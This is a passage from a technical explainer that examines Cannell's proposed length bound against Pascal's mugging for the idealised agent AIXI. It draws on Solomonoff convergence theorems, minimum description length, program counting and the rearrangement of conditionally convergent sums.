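His post also links to *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* (2010), which instead proposes that utility should grow only with the complexity of a scenario, so that a scenario worth N units has a Kolmogorov complexity of at least about N bits. A payoff of 1,000 units would then have a weight of at most about 2^-1000, and no short program could describe a scenario worth 3↑↑↑↑3 units. One commenter suggested that a short program could get round this by searching through all scenarios until it found one to which the agent's brain assigned a utility of −3↑↑↑↑3. The commenter later accepted that this fails, because the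 search has to compute the agent's utilities, which are uncomputable if they are tied to Kolmogorov complexity. The proposal would prevent a mugging by a single short program, but the sum over all programs could still diverge under AIXI's prior, as it does when utility equals the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts.

### The restriction to bounded utility

Cannell's original claim covered unbounded utility functions, for which de Blanc had proved that expected utility diverges. After a commenter referred him to de Blanc's paper, Cannell read it, called his claim an obvious mistake, and said that the limit should hold only for bounded utility.

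The principle is easy to prove for bounded utility. If every future is worth between −B and B units, a set of futures with probability p(F) contributes at most B × p(F), which goes to zero as p(F) does. The commenter therefore called the principle trivial. The principle alone also gives an agent little protection. If B is a trillion, futures with a total probability of one in a billion can still contribute up to 1,000 units, far more than a typical agent would lose by paying.

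The length bound goes further by specifying a program length beyond which the contribution should be negligible even if B is very large. The section "Do AIXI's bounded rewards prevent a mugging?" covers whether AIXI's limit on rewards would protect it without a length bound.

### Three separate claims

Cannell argues that long programs have little weight, that they cancel each other out, and that the payout hypothesis is a long program. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

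By definition, each program longer than the n-bit history has a prior weight below 2^-n. Its posterior weight also depends on the weight of the other consistent programs. Long programs can still matter as a group, even though each one has little weight. By Cannell's count, there are 2^(L−n−c) consistent noise programs of length L, each with a weight of 2^-L. Their number grows exactly as fast as their individual weight shrinks, so together they weigh 2^-(n+c) at every length. The total over all lengths would then be infinite, so self-delimiting programs must become rarer with length than he assumes (see "How far does a longer history narrow the hypotheses?").

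Programs longer than the history can't be ignored on the basis of their low weight alone, so the proposal depends on their contributions cancelling out. Cannell's averaging argument applies to noise programs, whose futures are random, but a commenter objected that more structured programs can also reproduce the history and use their remaining bits to describe large payoffs (see "Do programs longer than the history cancel out?").

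Even if everything beyond n bits cancelled perfectly, the agent would be safe only if every program in which the mugger carries out the threat were longer than n bits. Cannell thinks futures in which this happens are almost certainly improbable enough, but he doesn't estimate how long their programs are. He says the shortest consistent programs correspond to ordinary worlds, in which the mugger is joking, lying or crazy. That is plausible for the very shortest, but many other programs are longer than those but no longer than n bits, and the mugger could carry out the threat in one of them (see "Is the payout hypothesis longer than the history?").

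## How far does a longer history narrow the hypotheses?

A program that has fitted every observation in a history of n bits can keep a probability far above 2^-n, and a longer history need not reduce it. According to Cannell, an agent with that history can disregard scenarios less probable than about 2^-n, so every further bit halves the threshold, but such a program can remain above the threshold. Several theorems relate program length to the amount of data, but they limit the errors an agent makes while it learns a world and the complexity of the model worth choosing for a given data set.

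### The convergence theorem

Suppose that the world is deterministic and that a program of L bits generates the agent's entire sequence of percepts. No observation will ever rule this program out, so M(x) can't fall below 2^-L however long the history becomes. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the agent gave to each bit just before seeing it. If x_t is the t-th bit and x_<t is everything before it, then

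$$\prod_t M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \ge 2^{-L}, \quad\text{so}\quad \sum_t -\log_2 M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \le L$$

Each term of the sum measures the agent's surprise at one observation. A bit the agent gave a probability of 1/2 adds one unit of surprise, and a bit it gave a probability of 1/1024 adds ten. The total over the agent's lifetime can't exceed L, so the agent can give the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most L times. If p is the probability the agent gave the true bit, 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, so the sum of 1 − p over all observations is at most L ln 2, or about 0.69L. In a world with a 10,000-bit program, this limit is about 6,931.

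Solomonoff's theorem covers random worlds too. Let μ be the true probability distribution over percepts, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes it. In his 2007 article, Hutter measures the error at step t by comparing the agent's probability for each possible symbol a with the true one:

$$h_t = \sum_a \left(\sqrt{M(a \mid x_{<t})} - \sqrt{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}\right)^2, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}[h_t] \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

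E is the average over the histories that μ might produce, and for M the bound holds up to an additive constant. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) restates Solomonoff's original version, which is for binary sequences. That version sums the squared differences between the two probabilities, and its bound is half as large, again up to a constant.

If the laws of a world take 1,000 bits to state, the total expected error is at most about 693, whether the history runs to a million bits or a trillion. Noise doesn't raise this limit. A fair coin produces incompressible records, but the program that computes its probabilities is very short. The total error on a particular history can exceed the limit, but the chance that it does so by more than 20 is at most about 1 in 22,000.

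The number of errors must grow with the complexity of the world. Consider the 2^k sequences that start with k arbitrary bits and continue with 0s forever. Averaged over all of them, any predictor gives the true bit a probability of at most 1/2 at each of the first k steps, so its shortfalls from probability 1 add up to at least k/2 on average. Each sequence has a program only slightly longer than k bits. According to Hutter, a counting argument like this shows that errors proportional to K(μ) are unavoidable for most μ, and no other reasonable prior has an essentially better bound.

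Cannell is therefore right that an agent can't learn a long program from a short history. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) similarly states that Solomonoff's method successfully extrapolates a sequence once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it.

But the theorem doesn't determine when the errors occur. Suppose program E from the toy example is true, so the agent will see 999 zeros and then a large reward. E has 12 bits, which limits the agent's total surprise to 12 units. Just before step 1000, the agent gives the reward a probability of about 1 in 513, so its arrival adds nine units. This is within the limit, even though the history is by then more than 80 times as long as the program.

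### What the past teaches about the future

A separate bound covers the errors still to come after n observations. Hutter gives it, up to a constant, as

$$\sum_{t=n+1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}[h_t \mid x] \le \bigl[K(\mu \mid x) + K(n)\bigr]\ln 2$$

K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it can read the history x. Suppose every observation is the same image, which takes a million bits to describe. The convergence theorem allows a total error of about 693,000. After the agent sees the image once, K(μ | x) is only the length of an instruction to keep copying it, and the agent will make very few further errors.

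The history helps this much because the future resembles it. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that if the future is vastly different, K(μ | x) is almost as large as K(μ), and the agent has nearly as much left to learn as at the start. A world that follows familiar laws until a mugger's threat comes true lies between these cases. The agent can learn the laws from its history, but K(μ | x) still includes the bits needed to describe the trigger and the payout, and more ordinary observations don't reduce them.

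The choice of universal machine affects all these limits. If switching machines requires a 10,000-bit interpreter, the limit on total error can rise by up to 6,931. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large.

### Partial patterns and imperfect predictors

The convergence theorem requires a computable distribution for the whole sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, study sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The even bits are easy to predict, but if no computable distribution generates the odd bits, the K(μ) ln 2 bound does not apply.

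They prove that a normalised version of M does learn this pattern, along with any other computable pattern in part of a sequence. Normalising means rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they add up to 1. Without it, M can fail, because programs that print nothing after an odd bit can keep a share of the weight that doesn't shrink to zero. AIXI's formula doesn't include this rescaling.

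Even with normalisation, learning can be slow. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) show that for some computable patterns the summed error on the predictable bits grows without limit, though possibly very slowly. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but their bound on it roughly quadruples with every bit added to the pattern's program, whereas the bound in the convergence theorem rises by only 0.69 per bit. They don't know whether the exponential growth is necessary.

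A better bound holds for classification, where an agent sees arbitrary inputs and has to predict a label for each. For example, the rule for telling black-and-white films from colour ones is simple, even though a realistic distribution over films would be extremely complicated. If the rule has a k-bit program that runs within a fixed time limit, the sum of squared errors grows only polynomially with k.

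Any agent that someone could build would only approximate AIXI, which weakens the guarantee further. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose logarithmic loss, averaged over worlds drawn from the prior, is up to η bits worse than the ideal predictor's. Its squared error in a particular world μ can then be on the order of η · 2^K(μ). If η is a thousandth of a bit and K(μ) is 30 bits, this is about a million, ignoring constants, while the ideal predictor's limit is about 21.

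The proof uses a beginning to which the ideal mixture assigns a small probability q. Replacing the next N predictions after it with coin flips adds at most qN bits to the average loss, so N can be very large before the added loss exceeds the allowed η. In a deterministic world where this beginning is certain, each of these N predictions adds 1/2 to the squared error, but averaged over all worlds by prior weight, the extra error is only of the order of η. The approximation can therefore be very accurate on average and still very poor in improbable worlds, which are the ones that matter in a mugging.

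### Minimum description length

In one well-established method, the length of the data does limit the length of a useful hypothesis. The minimum description length principle (MDL) chooses the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data. In the simple version in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the description is a two-part code. The first part states a hypothesis H, and the second encodes the data D with the help of H. The best hypothesis minimises

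$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Suppose a record of 1,000 bits contains 900 zeros and 100 ones in no apparent order. Under the hypothesis that each bit has a 0.9 probability of being zero, an efficient code uses about 0.15 bits for each zero and 3.3 bits for each one, or about 469 bits in total. The table uses an assumed length of 20 bits for the statement of this hypothesis and omits the few bits that mark where each part ends.

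| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each bit is 0 with a probability of 0.9 | 20 | 469 | 489 |
| The record is exactly this one | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The second part of the description can't have a negative length, so a hypothesis of more than 1,000 bits makes the whole description longer than a literal copy of the data, and MDL rejects it. Once the 489-bit description is available, MDL also rejects any hypothesis of more than 489 bits. The cut-off is the length of the shortest description found so far, which may be well below n.

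A literal copy of the data fits perfectly but captures no regularity. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that an empty hypothesis leaves all the data to be described literally, with no generalisation. Rathmanner and Hutter compare hypotheses at the other extreme, which contain the data, to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to their model of the planets to make it match every observation.

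Cannell's bound applies to AIXI's deterministic programs, not to H alone. These programs have to contain both parts of the code because they must reproduce every bit of the history. In the example, the statistical law takes 20 bits, but the complete program takes about 489. For a history with no pattern, even the shortest consistent program is usually longer than n bits. A strict limit of n would then exclude every explanation of the history, while MDL would select the literal copy.

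### Why MDL doesn't justify ignoring payoffs

An efficient code for the data has length −log₂ P(D | H), where P(D | H) is the probability that hypothesis H assigns to the data. MDL minimises the total length of the hypothesis and the encoded data, which is the same as maximising 2^-L(H) × P(D | H), so it selects the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. AIXI instead keeps every consistent hypothesis and adds up their weighted rewards.

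After 999 zeros, programs A and E both fit the data perfectly, so the second part of the code is empty for each. A takes 3 bits and E takes 12, so MDL selects A. Although E is far shorter than the history, it is still nine bits longer than A, and that gap would be the same whether E's reward were one unit or 3↑↑↑↑3.

This choice is reasonable for prediction, since A is 512 times as probable as E. To make a decision, the agent also needs to know how much it would gain if E were true, and neither part of the code contains that information. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of two-part sum as a description-length objective for transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. One term is the length of the model, and the other is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the correct outputs.

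An agent that acted only on the hypothesis MDL selects would refuse the mugger, but it would also overlook ordinary dangers. Suppose only two hypotheses fit the data: that a house is safe, and, one bit longer, that it will catch fire tonight unless the agent acts. The second hypothesis then has a probability of one third, but MDL selects the first, so the agent does nothing.

Relying on a single hypothesis also slows learning. There may be almost 2^L programs shorter than the true L-bit program, and an agent that always trusts the shortest consistent one might go through many of them, trusting each until it makes an error. If the true program is 20 bits long, the agent could make up to about a million errors, whereas an agent that mixes all the programs gives the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential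 Prediction*, prove that predictions based on MDL converge, but with an exponentially larger error bound than for a mixture. They also find that one of the ways to predict with MDL converges only if the selected hypothesis eventually stops changing.

### The probability that a pattern breaks

How confident should AIXI be, after a long regular history, that the next bit will continue the pattern? For a binary sequence x, let x̄_n be the bit that would break the pattern at step n, and let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Hutter proves that, up to constant factors,

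$$2^{-K(n)} \le M(\bar{x}_n \mid x_{<n}) \le 2^{\,2Km(x_{1:n})-K(n)}$$

The lower bound holds for every history, and a simple construction proves it. We can modify any program p that reproduces the first n − 1 bits by putting a short routine in front of it that runs p, counts the bits it prints, and flips the n-th. Encoding n in the routine takes K(n) bits and the other instructions take a fixed number of bits, c, so the modified program is K(n) + c bits longer than p.

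The same change works for every program that fits the history. Each has a copy that fits equally well and then breaks the pattern, with a weight smaller by a factor of 2^(K(n)+c). Together, the copies hold at least 2^-(K(n)+c) of the total weight. Even a very complicated history doesn't make the copies rarer, because the programs they contain already reproduce it.

Stating a whole number takes few bits. Up to a constant,

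$$K(n) \le \log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$$

For n = 1,000,000, the right-hand side is about 19.9 + 8.6 = 28.6 bits, so the probability of a break at the millionth step is at least about 1 in 400 million, ignoring constants. Cannell's threshold for the same history is 2^-1,000,000, which has about 300,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Even if the routine needed another 100 bits, the probability would still be at least about 1 in 5 × 10^38.

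The upper bound is much less useful, because its extra factor of 2^(2Km) grows with the complexity of the sequence. For an endless run of 1s, Km is a small constant, so the two bounds agree up to a constant factor, and M(0 | 1^n) is of the order of 2^-K(n). But if Km is above about 14 bits, the upper bound at the millionth step can exceed 1, in which case it rules nothing out. For a realistic history, only the lower bound and the convergence theorem remain useful.

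The probability of a break falls unevenly as the history grows. For most n, K(n) is at least log₂ n, so 2^-K(n) is at most 1/n, but some numbers have much shorter descriptions, and the probability peaks at those lengths. Rathmanner and Hutter note that M assigns a higher probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are almost negligible. AIXI's predictions keep these peaks because its record has an exact length, whereas a person who had lost count would smooth them out by averaging over the possible lengths.

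More familiar methods give similarly modest confidence. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the chance of a first failure after n successes as 1 in n + 2. Hutter recounts that Laplace assumed the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and so put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

The probability of a break at any later step declines even more slowly. For a run of 1s, the lower bounds for all steps after the millionth add up to about 3.5 per cent, ignoring constants. After the trillionth step, the sum is 1.7 per cent, so making the history a million times longer only halves the bound. The constants may make both figures much smaller, but they don't change how slowly the bound falls. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because the bound still tends to zero.

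Including the bits needed to state a number also corrects Cannell's count of noise programs, which gave every program length the same total weight. A self-delimiting program that ends with m literal bits must encode where they stop, for instance by stating m. There are 2^m ways to fill those bits, and each resulting program has a weight of about 2^-(m+K(m)), so their total weight is about 2^-K(m). The sum of these totals over all m is finite.

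Hutter's construction also works for more than one wrong bit. At step n, the routine could start another program that generates an entirely new future. If this program takes r bits, the modified copies hold at least about 2^-(K(n)+r) of the total weight. Ignoring constants, a future that takes 1,000 bits to describe still has a probability of at least about 2^-1029 after a million observations.

### Programs that fit equally well

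The routine needs K(n) bits only because it switches at a particular step. A program can instead switch when an event occurs, such as the agent handing money to a stranger who has made a certain threat. It then doesn't need to contain a step number, so a longer history doesn't increase the number of bits needed to describe the switch.

As with programs A and E, the posterior weights of any two programs p and q that fit the whole history x keep the ratio of their priors:

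$$\frac{P(p \mid x)}{P(q \mid x)} = \frac{2^{-L(p)}}{2^{-L(q)}} = 2^{\,L(q)-L(p)}$$

This ratio doesn't depend on the length of the history. If q is 100 bits longer than p, then p is about 10^30 times as probable, whether the agent has seen a hundred bits or a trillion. The ratio is also the same whether p and q are 50 and 150 bits long or 1,000,000 and 1,000,100. A program longer than the history can therefore have substantial posterior weight if the other programs consistent with the history are nearly as long.

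Observations do separate hypotheses that give them different probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each toss favours the correct hypothesis over a fair coin by about 0.029 bits on average, so 1,000 tosses typically shift the ratio between their probabilities by 29 bits, a factor of about 500 million. The next table compares this case with other rivals of a correct hypothesis.

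| Rival hypothesis | Change in its relative weight after 1,000 more observations |
|---|---|
| It predicts a bit that doesn't occur | Falls to zero |
| The coin is fair, when it really lands heads 60 per cent of the time | Typically falls by a factor of about 500 million |
| It copies the data literally, when a short law predicts every bit | Falls by a factor of 2^1000 |
| It follows the correct law until a step still to come | None |
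| It follows the correct law until the agent does something it has never done | None |

An agent that has always refused to pay has no observations of what happens after it pays. If the payout hypothesis and an ordinary explanation differ only in what they predict would follow payment, no number of refusals can change the ratio of their probabilities. Observations can rule out the payout hypothesis directly only after the agent pays, although broken promises from earlier muggers may count against related hypotheses (see "Do AIXI's bounded rewards prevent a mugging?").

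## Do programs longer than the history cancel out?

Cannell argues that long programs can be ignored because nearly all of them are noise programs, whose random futures average out. A commenter on *The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle* objected that many long programs are nothing like noise.

### Bits the agent hasn't observed yet

A program doesn't have to store the history literally. According to the commenter, it can reproduce x from about K(x) bits and use the remaining bits to describe things the agent hasn't observed, some of which may have very high utility. Such programs are called structured programs below. E in the toy example is a small structured program. It is nine bits longer than A, and those nine bits don't affect the first 999 percepts but produce a large reward at step 1000.

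Cannell replied that the objection contradicted itself. The programs of K(x) bits are the shortest that fit the history, and he identified them with the ordinary worlds in which the mugger is joking, lying or crazy. If K(x) bits already account for everything observed, he argued, the extra bits of a longer program are unobservable and can't affect utility. Such a program would only repeat a short one already in the sum.

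This argument treats bits that the agent hasn't observed yet as if it could never observe them. Some bits really are unobservable, such as those specifying the colour of a stone on a planet the agent will never see. AIXI's rewards are part of its percepts, so unobservable bits can't influence what it does, and Cannell is right about them. But E's nine extra bits determine a future percept and the reward inside it. E outputs the same history as A but a different percept at step 1000, so it isn't a repeat of A.

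The reply also undermines Cannell's own averaging argument. Like E's leftover bits, the bits that remain after a noise program has printed the history had no effect on the past but determine what comes next. If leftover bits couldn't affect utility, noise programs would have no random futures to average.

Cannell's post also associates long programs with chaos. He writes that in the more complex universes, causality collapses and the mugger's words lose their meaning. But a long program can describe an orderly world, since most of its length may be recorded noise. Adding a few hundred bits about a future event makes such a program slightly longer without changing the world's laws.

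### Counting noise programs and structured programs

Neither side in the exchange put numbers on the disagreement, but Cannell's way of counting programs makes it possible to do so. Leaving out the header, Cannell counts about 2^(L−n) noise programs of length L. A structured program needs about K(x) bits for the history. It has L − K(x) bits left, which gives at least about 2^(L−K(x)) programs. The ratio is

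$$\frac{2^{\,L-K(x)}}{2^{\,L-n}} = 2^{\,n-K(x)}$$

The exponent, n − K(x), is the number of bits by which the history can be compressed, called its redundancy. If the history has 1,000 bits and its shortest program has 100, the exponent is 900.

| Program length, L | Noise programs | Structured programs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 1 |
| 500 | none | 2^400 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2^900 |
| 1,100 | 2^100 | 2^1000 |
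| 2,000 | 2^1000 | 2^1900 |

Chaotic programs multiply at the maximum possible rate, as Cannell wrote. But structured programs also double in number with every added bit, and they first appear at a length 900 bits shorter, so they outnumber the chaotic ones by a factor of 2^900, or about 10^271, at every length from 1,000 bits upwards. This constant ratio contradicts Cannell's claim that the chaotic programs come to dominate as programs get longer.

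Both counts are too high because they treat every way of filling the free bits as a valid program. The commenter suggested that the true number of programs of length L is smaller than 2^L by a constant factor, but *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* shows that on a universal self-delimiting machine, the probability that a random N-bit string is a halting program tends to zero as N grows. The correction applies to both kinds of program, and at the lengths in the table it changes the exponent of 900 by a couple of dozen at most, again ignoring constants.

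The noise programs' share of the posterior follows from the same numbers. Together, the noise programs that fit x have a weight of about 2^-n. All consistent programs together have a weight of M(x), which is at least about 2^-K(x). The share is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2^{-n}}{2^{-K(x)}} = 2^{-(n-K(x))}$$

In the example, this is 2^-900. If the history has no pattern, K(x) is close to n and noise programs can keep a substantial share of the posterior, so Cannell's picture fits an agent that has seen only static. But the share falls quickly once the history has any regularity. If a record of a trillion bits compresses by only one per cent, its redundancy is ten billion bits and the noise programs' share is about 2^-10,000,000,000.

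Cannell's figure of 2^-n also comes from his belief that each observed bit rules out exactly half of AIXI's hypotheses. The commenter pointed out that the agent reads bits of a program's output, not bits of its source code. An observed bit removes half of the weight only if the agent had given that bit a probability of one half. In the toy example, the fifth 0 removed only 10.5 per cent. After the 1,000-bit history in the table, the surviving programs hold about 2^-100 of the original weight, whereas Cannell's rule would leave 2^-1000.

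The commenter suggested replacing n with K(x) in Cannell's conclusions, and thought they would then still hold qualitatively. But K(x) would be useless as a length limit, because the shortest program consistent with x already has about K(x) bits. The limit would exclude nearly all the alternatives to that program, including the ordinary ones an agent needs to make sensible decisions.

Hutter gives a rough formula for what an unobserved future costs. If y is a possible continuation of the history, the agent's posterior belief in it is about

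$$M(y \mid x) \approx 2^{-K(y \mid x)}$$

Here K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it can read x. The formula penalizes an unusual future by the number of bits needed to describe it given the past, and has no separate penalty that grows with n. Hutter warns that the formula is only a qualitative guide. It fails, for example, when the agent predicts one symbol at a time, because a single symbol always has a short description.

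### How much weight the long programs hold

Each program longer than the history has a tiny weight, but together they have much more, because every short program has long versions that do exactly the same thing.

The extra bits can't simply go on the end, because no extension of a valid self-delimiting program is itself valid, as *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* explains. They can go at the front, though. The padded version of a program p starts by stating a number m, then has m arbitrary bits that the machine skips, and ends with p. Stating m takes K(m) bits, and the instruction to skip takes a fixed number, c. Each padded version has the weight

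$$2^{-(L(p)+m+K(m)+c)}$$

As with noise programs, the 2^m ways to fill the free bits cancel the m in the exponent, so all the versions together have 2^-(K(m)+c) times the weight of p. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) uses a similar method to turn an ordinary program of at most n bits into a self-delimiting one, by padding it to a fixed length and putting a K(n)-bit code for that length in front.

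If m = n, every padded version is longer than the history. Since every consistent program can be padded this way, programs longer than n bits hold at least about 2^-K(n) of the posterior. For a history of 1,000 bits, K(n) is at most about 16.6 bits, so these programs hold at least about 1/100,000 of the posterior, ignoring constants. Cannell's threshold for this history is 2^-1000.

The share is larger still when we include every m from n upwards. It is then at least of the order of

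$$\sum_{m \ge n} 2^{-K(m)}$$

This is the same slowly converging sum that bounds the probability of a later break in a pattern. Bauwens (2013), in *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness*, notes that its tail, the sum of all terms from some point onwards, is at least as large, up to a constant factor, as the tail of any convergent series that a computer could generate. Comparing it with the series 1/(m (log₂ m)²) gives about 7 per cent for n = 1,000, again ignoring constants. Andreev shows that the point at which the tail falls below 2^-j grows faster than any computable function of j. So no computable formula can give, for every j, a length beyond which the remaining programs are sure to hold less than 2^-j of the posterior.

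Most people would not count a padded program as a new hypothesis. It describes the same environment as the original, where an environment is a rule that gives the agent's percepts for each course of action. Hutter's article states that the sum over programs equals, up to a constant factor, a sum over environments:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

ν(x) is the probability that environment ν gives to the history, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. All the padded versions of a program now belong to one term, and the length that matters is that of the shortest version. Removing the padded versions would hardly affect the agent, because A and E would each lose about the same fraction of their weight. If the length bound is to do anything, it has to exclude environments whose shortest program is longer than the history.

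As a group, these environments aren't negligible either. Take the history x with n = 1,000 and K(x) = 100, and consider environments that reproduce it, then produce 2,000 particular bits, then only 0s. Most of them have no program much shorter than 2,100 bits, more than twice the length of the history, but there are 2^2000 of them. Stating the number 2,000 takes at most about 18 bits, so together they have at least about 2^-18, or 1 in 240,000, of the weight of the shortest program for x, ignoring constants. This family is equivalent to one quite simple hypothesis, that the agent will see 2,000 coin flips.

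Even after allowing for duplicates, Cannell therefore needs the long programs' effects on the decision to cancel.

### What drops out of a comparison

To choose between paying and refusing, the agent needs only the difference in expected utility:

$$EU(\text{pay}) - EU(\text{refuse}) = \sum_{q} P(q \mid x)\,\bigl[U(q,\text{pay}) - U(q,\text{refuse})\bigr]$$

Noise programs ignore the agent's action, so the bracket is exactly zero for each of them. Each drops out on its own, which doesn't require averaging over many programs or a mean utility of zero. But a program that gives different rewards after payment and refusal keeps its full term in the sum, however many noise programs have the same length.

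Cannell's argument seems to show otherwise because it uses the average utility at each length. Suppose that, at some length, one program gives a million units more if the agent pays, and about a million noise programs treat both actions alike. The average difference between paying and refusing is then about one unit, and with twice as many noise programs it would be about half a unit. AIXI instead adds up the differences, which gives a million units in both cases, and multiplies the sum by the weight of a program of that length.

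Some of the strange futures in Cannell's post may also depend on the agent's action. If the god who grants infinite heaven or hell would appear whether or not the agent paid, the program doesn't affect the comparison between actions. If the god appears only because the agent paid, the program has to read the agent's action and respond to it, so it isn't a noise program in the sense the count requires.

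### The imbalance that remains

Programs that respond to the agent's action could still cancel each other, since for every long program that rewards payment there may be another that punishes it. Cannell's averaging argument is more relevant here, although some difference remains after averaging.

A commenter on the post reported simulating expected utility with a wide range of extreme outcomes. The improbable scenarios behaved much like a random walk, in which each step goes forwards or backwards at random. After N steps, the walker is typically about √N steps from the start. The commenter therefore estimated the net effect of N improbable scenarios as the typical utility, times the probability of one scenario, times √N. By this estimate, many such scenarios together have a larger net effect than one alone.

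Combining this estimate with Cannell's count shows how the remainder depends on length. Suppose that each of the 2^(L−n) programs of length L favours paying or refusing by u units, with the direction chosen at random. The sum of their differences is typically about u times the square root of their number, or u · 2^((L−n)/2). Multiplying by the weight of each program gives

$$2^{-L} \cdot u \cdot 2^{(L-n)/2} = u \cdot 2^{-(L+n)/2}$$

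If all the programs favoured the same action, the total would be u · 2^-n at every length. If their directions are random, the remainder starts at that value when L = n and shrinks by a factor of √2 with each extra bit of program length. If u is the same at every length and the directions are independent, the remainders for all lengths from n upwards add up to about 1.4 · u · 2^-n. For bounded utility, this total quickly goes to zero as the history grows, as Cannell expected.

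But the count should include structured programs that respond to the agent's action. Replacing n with K(x) gives a remainder of about u · 2^-((L+K(x))/2), assuming that their directions are random too. In the example with K(x) = 100, programs of 120 bits leave about u · 2^-110. The shortest ordinary program has a weight of 2^-100, so this remainder affects the decision as much as u/1,024 units in the ordinary world. If u is 10,000, that is about ten units, which may be more than the mugger is asking for. At 1,000 bits, the remainder would matter only if u were about 10^135 or more. The remainder shrinks smoothly as L grows, with no sudden drop when L passes n.

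These figures depend on u staying bounded. If u grows with L, the remainder shrinks only if u grows more slowly than 2^(L/2). If u = 2^L, for example, the remainder in the formula for programs that store the history literally becomes 2^((L−n)/2), which is 1 when L = n, 32 when L = n + 10, and 1,024 when L = n + 20. The remainder left after averaging then grows with every added bit, and the payoffs that short programs can compute grow far faster than 2^L.

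The commenter made a related point about agents whose utility has a high but finite limit. Observations may change the contribution of improbable hypotheses by only a small fraction of that limit, but if the limit is enormous, the change can still be large compared with five dollars.

The assumption of random directions is also doubtful. Two programs with opposite payoffs of size R cancel exactly only if they have the same weight. If a program that rewards payment has L bits and its opposite has L + 1, half of the weighted payoff remains:

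$$2^{-L}R - 2^{-(L+1)}R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,2^{-L}R$$

If two opposing programs differ in length by ten bits, 99.9 per cent of the shorter one's weight remains after they cancel. The mugger's statement is part of the history, so a program can refer to it. "Do what he said" and "do the opposite of what he said" may take nearly the same number of bits, but the total weights of all such programs need not match. The choice of universal machine alone can make one of them shorter. Assigning each program a random direction is a convenient way to model ignorance, but AIXI has definite weights and acts on any imbalance between them.

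### When the order of addition matters

Even if every program had a perfect opposite, that wouldn't show that the programs cancel out unless the sum converges absolutely, meaning that it stays finite when we replace every term with its absolute value. The total of an absolutely convergent series is the same in any order. If a series has a finite total only because positive and negative terms offset each other, the total depends on the order in which we add them.

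Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, illustrate this with the series

$$1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \cdots = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Taking two positive terms for every negative one gives a different total, although every term still appears exactly once:

$$\left(1 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac12\right) + \left(\tfrac15 + \tfrac17 - \tfrac14\right) + \cdots = 1.5 \ln 2 \approx 1.04$$

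By Riemann's rearrangement theorem, a suitable order can produce any total whatever, including plus or minus infinity.

The same series can arise as an expected utility. In the Pasadena game, which Lauwers and Vallentyne take from Nover and Hájek, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes k tosses, the player wins 2^k/k units when k is odd and loses that amount when k is even. The probability of needing k tosses is 2^-k, so the weighted payoffs are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* reverses the signs and shows that the total is −ln 2 in the usual order, but 0 if four positive terms follow each negative one. A commenter there adds that such a sum isn't an expected utility, because the mathematical definition of an expectation requires absolute convergence.

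Pairing each positive term with a negative one means choosing an order in which to add the terms. Cannell's formula groups programs by length, but length depends on the universal machine. Two programs that cancel within one group on one machine could be in different groups on another.

Lauwers and Vallentyne defend natural orders. They argue that a value is determinate if every order that respects the structure of the probabilities and payoffs gives the same total. Their conditions rule out orders that skip intermediate values or favour one side without reason, and under these conditions the Pasadena game is worth ln 2. They also describe a variant whose value remains partly indeterminate, in which each positive payoff is split into several payoffs of almost the same size with smaller probabilities. For example, the half chance of winning 2 units becomes a quarter chance of slightly less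 than 2 and a quarter chance of slightly more. Adding the terms by size of payoff still gives ln 2. Adding them from most to least probable gives only half of ln 2, because the split payoffs now come later than the losses they used to offset.

Padding similarly divides the weight of one environment in AIXI among many longer programs. If the sum depends on the order of its terms, an agent that adds up programs in order of length may therefore get a different total from one that adds up environments in order of the length of their shortest programs. The division makes no difference if the sum converges absolutely.

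De Blanc's sums for unbounded utility are worse than the Pasadena game's. Their terms don't shrink towards zero, so no order gives a finite total. Pairing terms can hide this. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … seems to equal 0 if we pair each 1 with the −1 after it, but 1 if we leave the first 1 alone and pair each −1 with the 1 after it.

An absolutely convergent sum stays that way when the agent learns something. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* proves this for any observation Y with a probability above zero:

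$$\sum_i P(X_i \mid Y)\,|U(X_i)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{P(Y)} \sum_i P(X_i)\,|U(X_i)|$$

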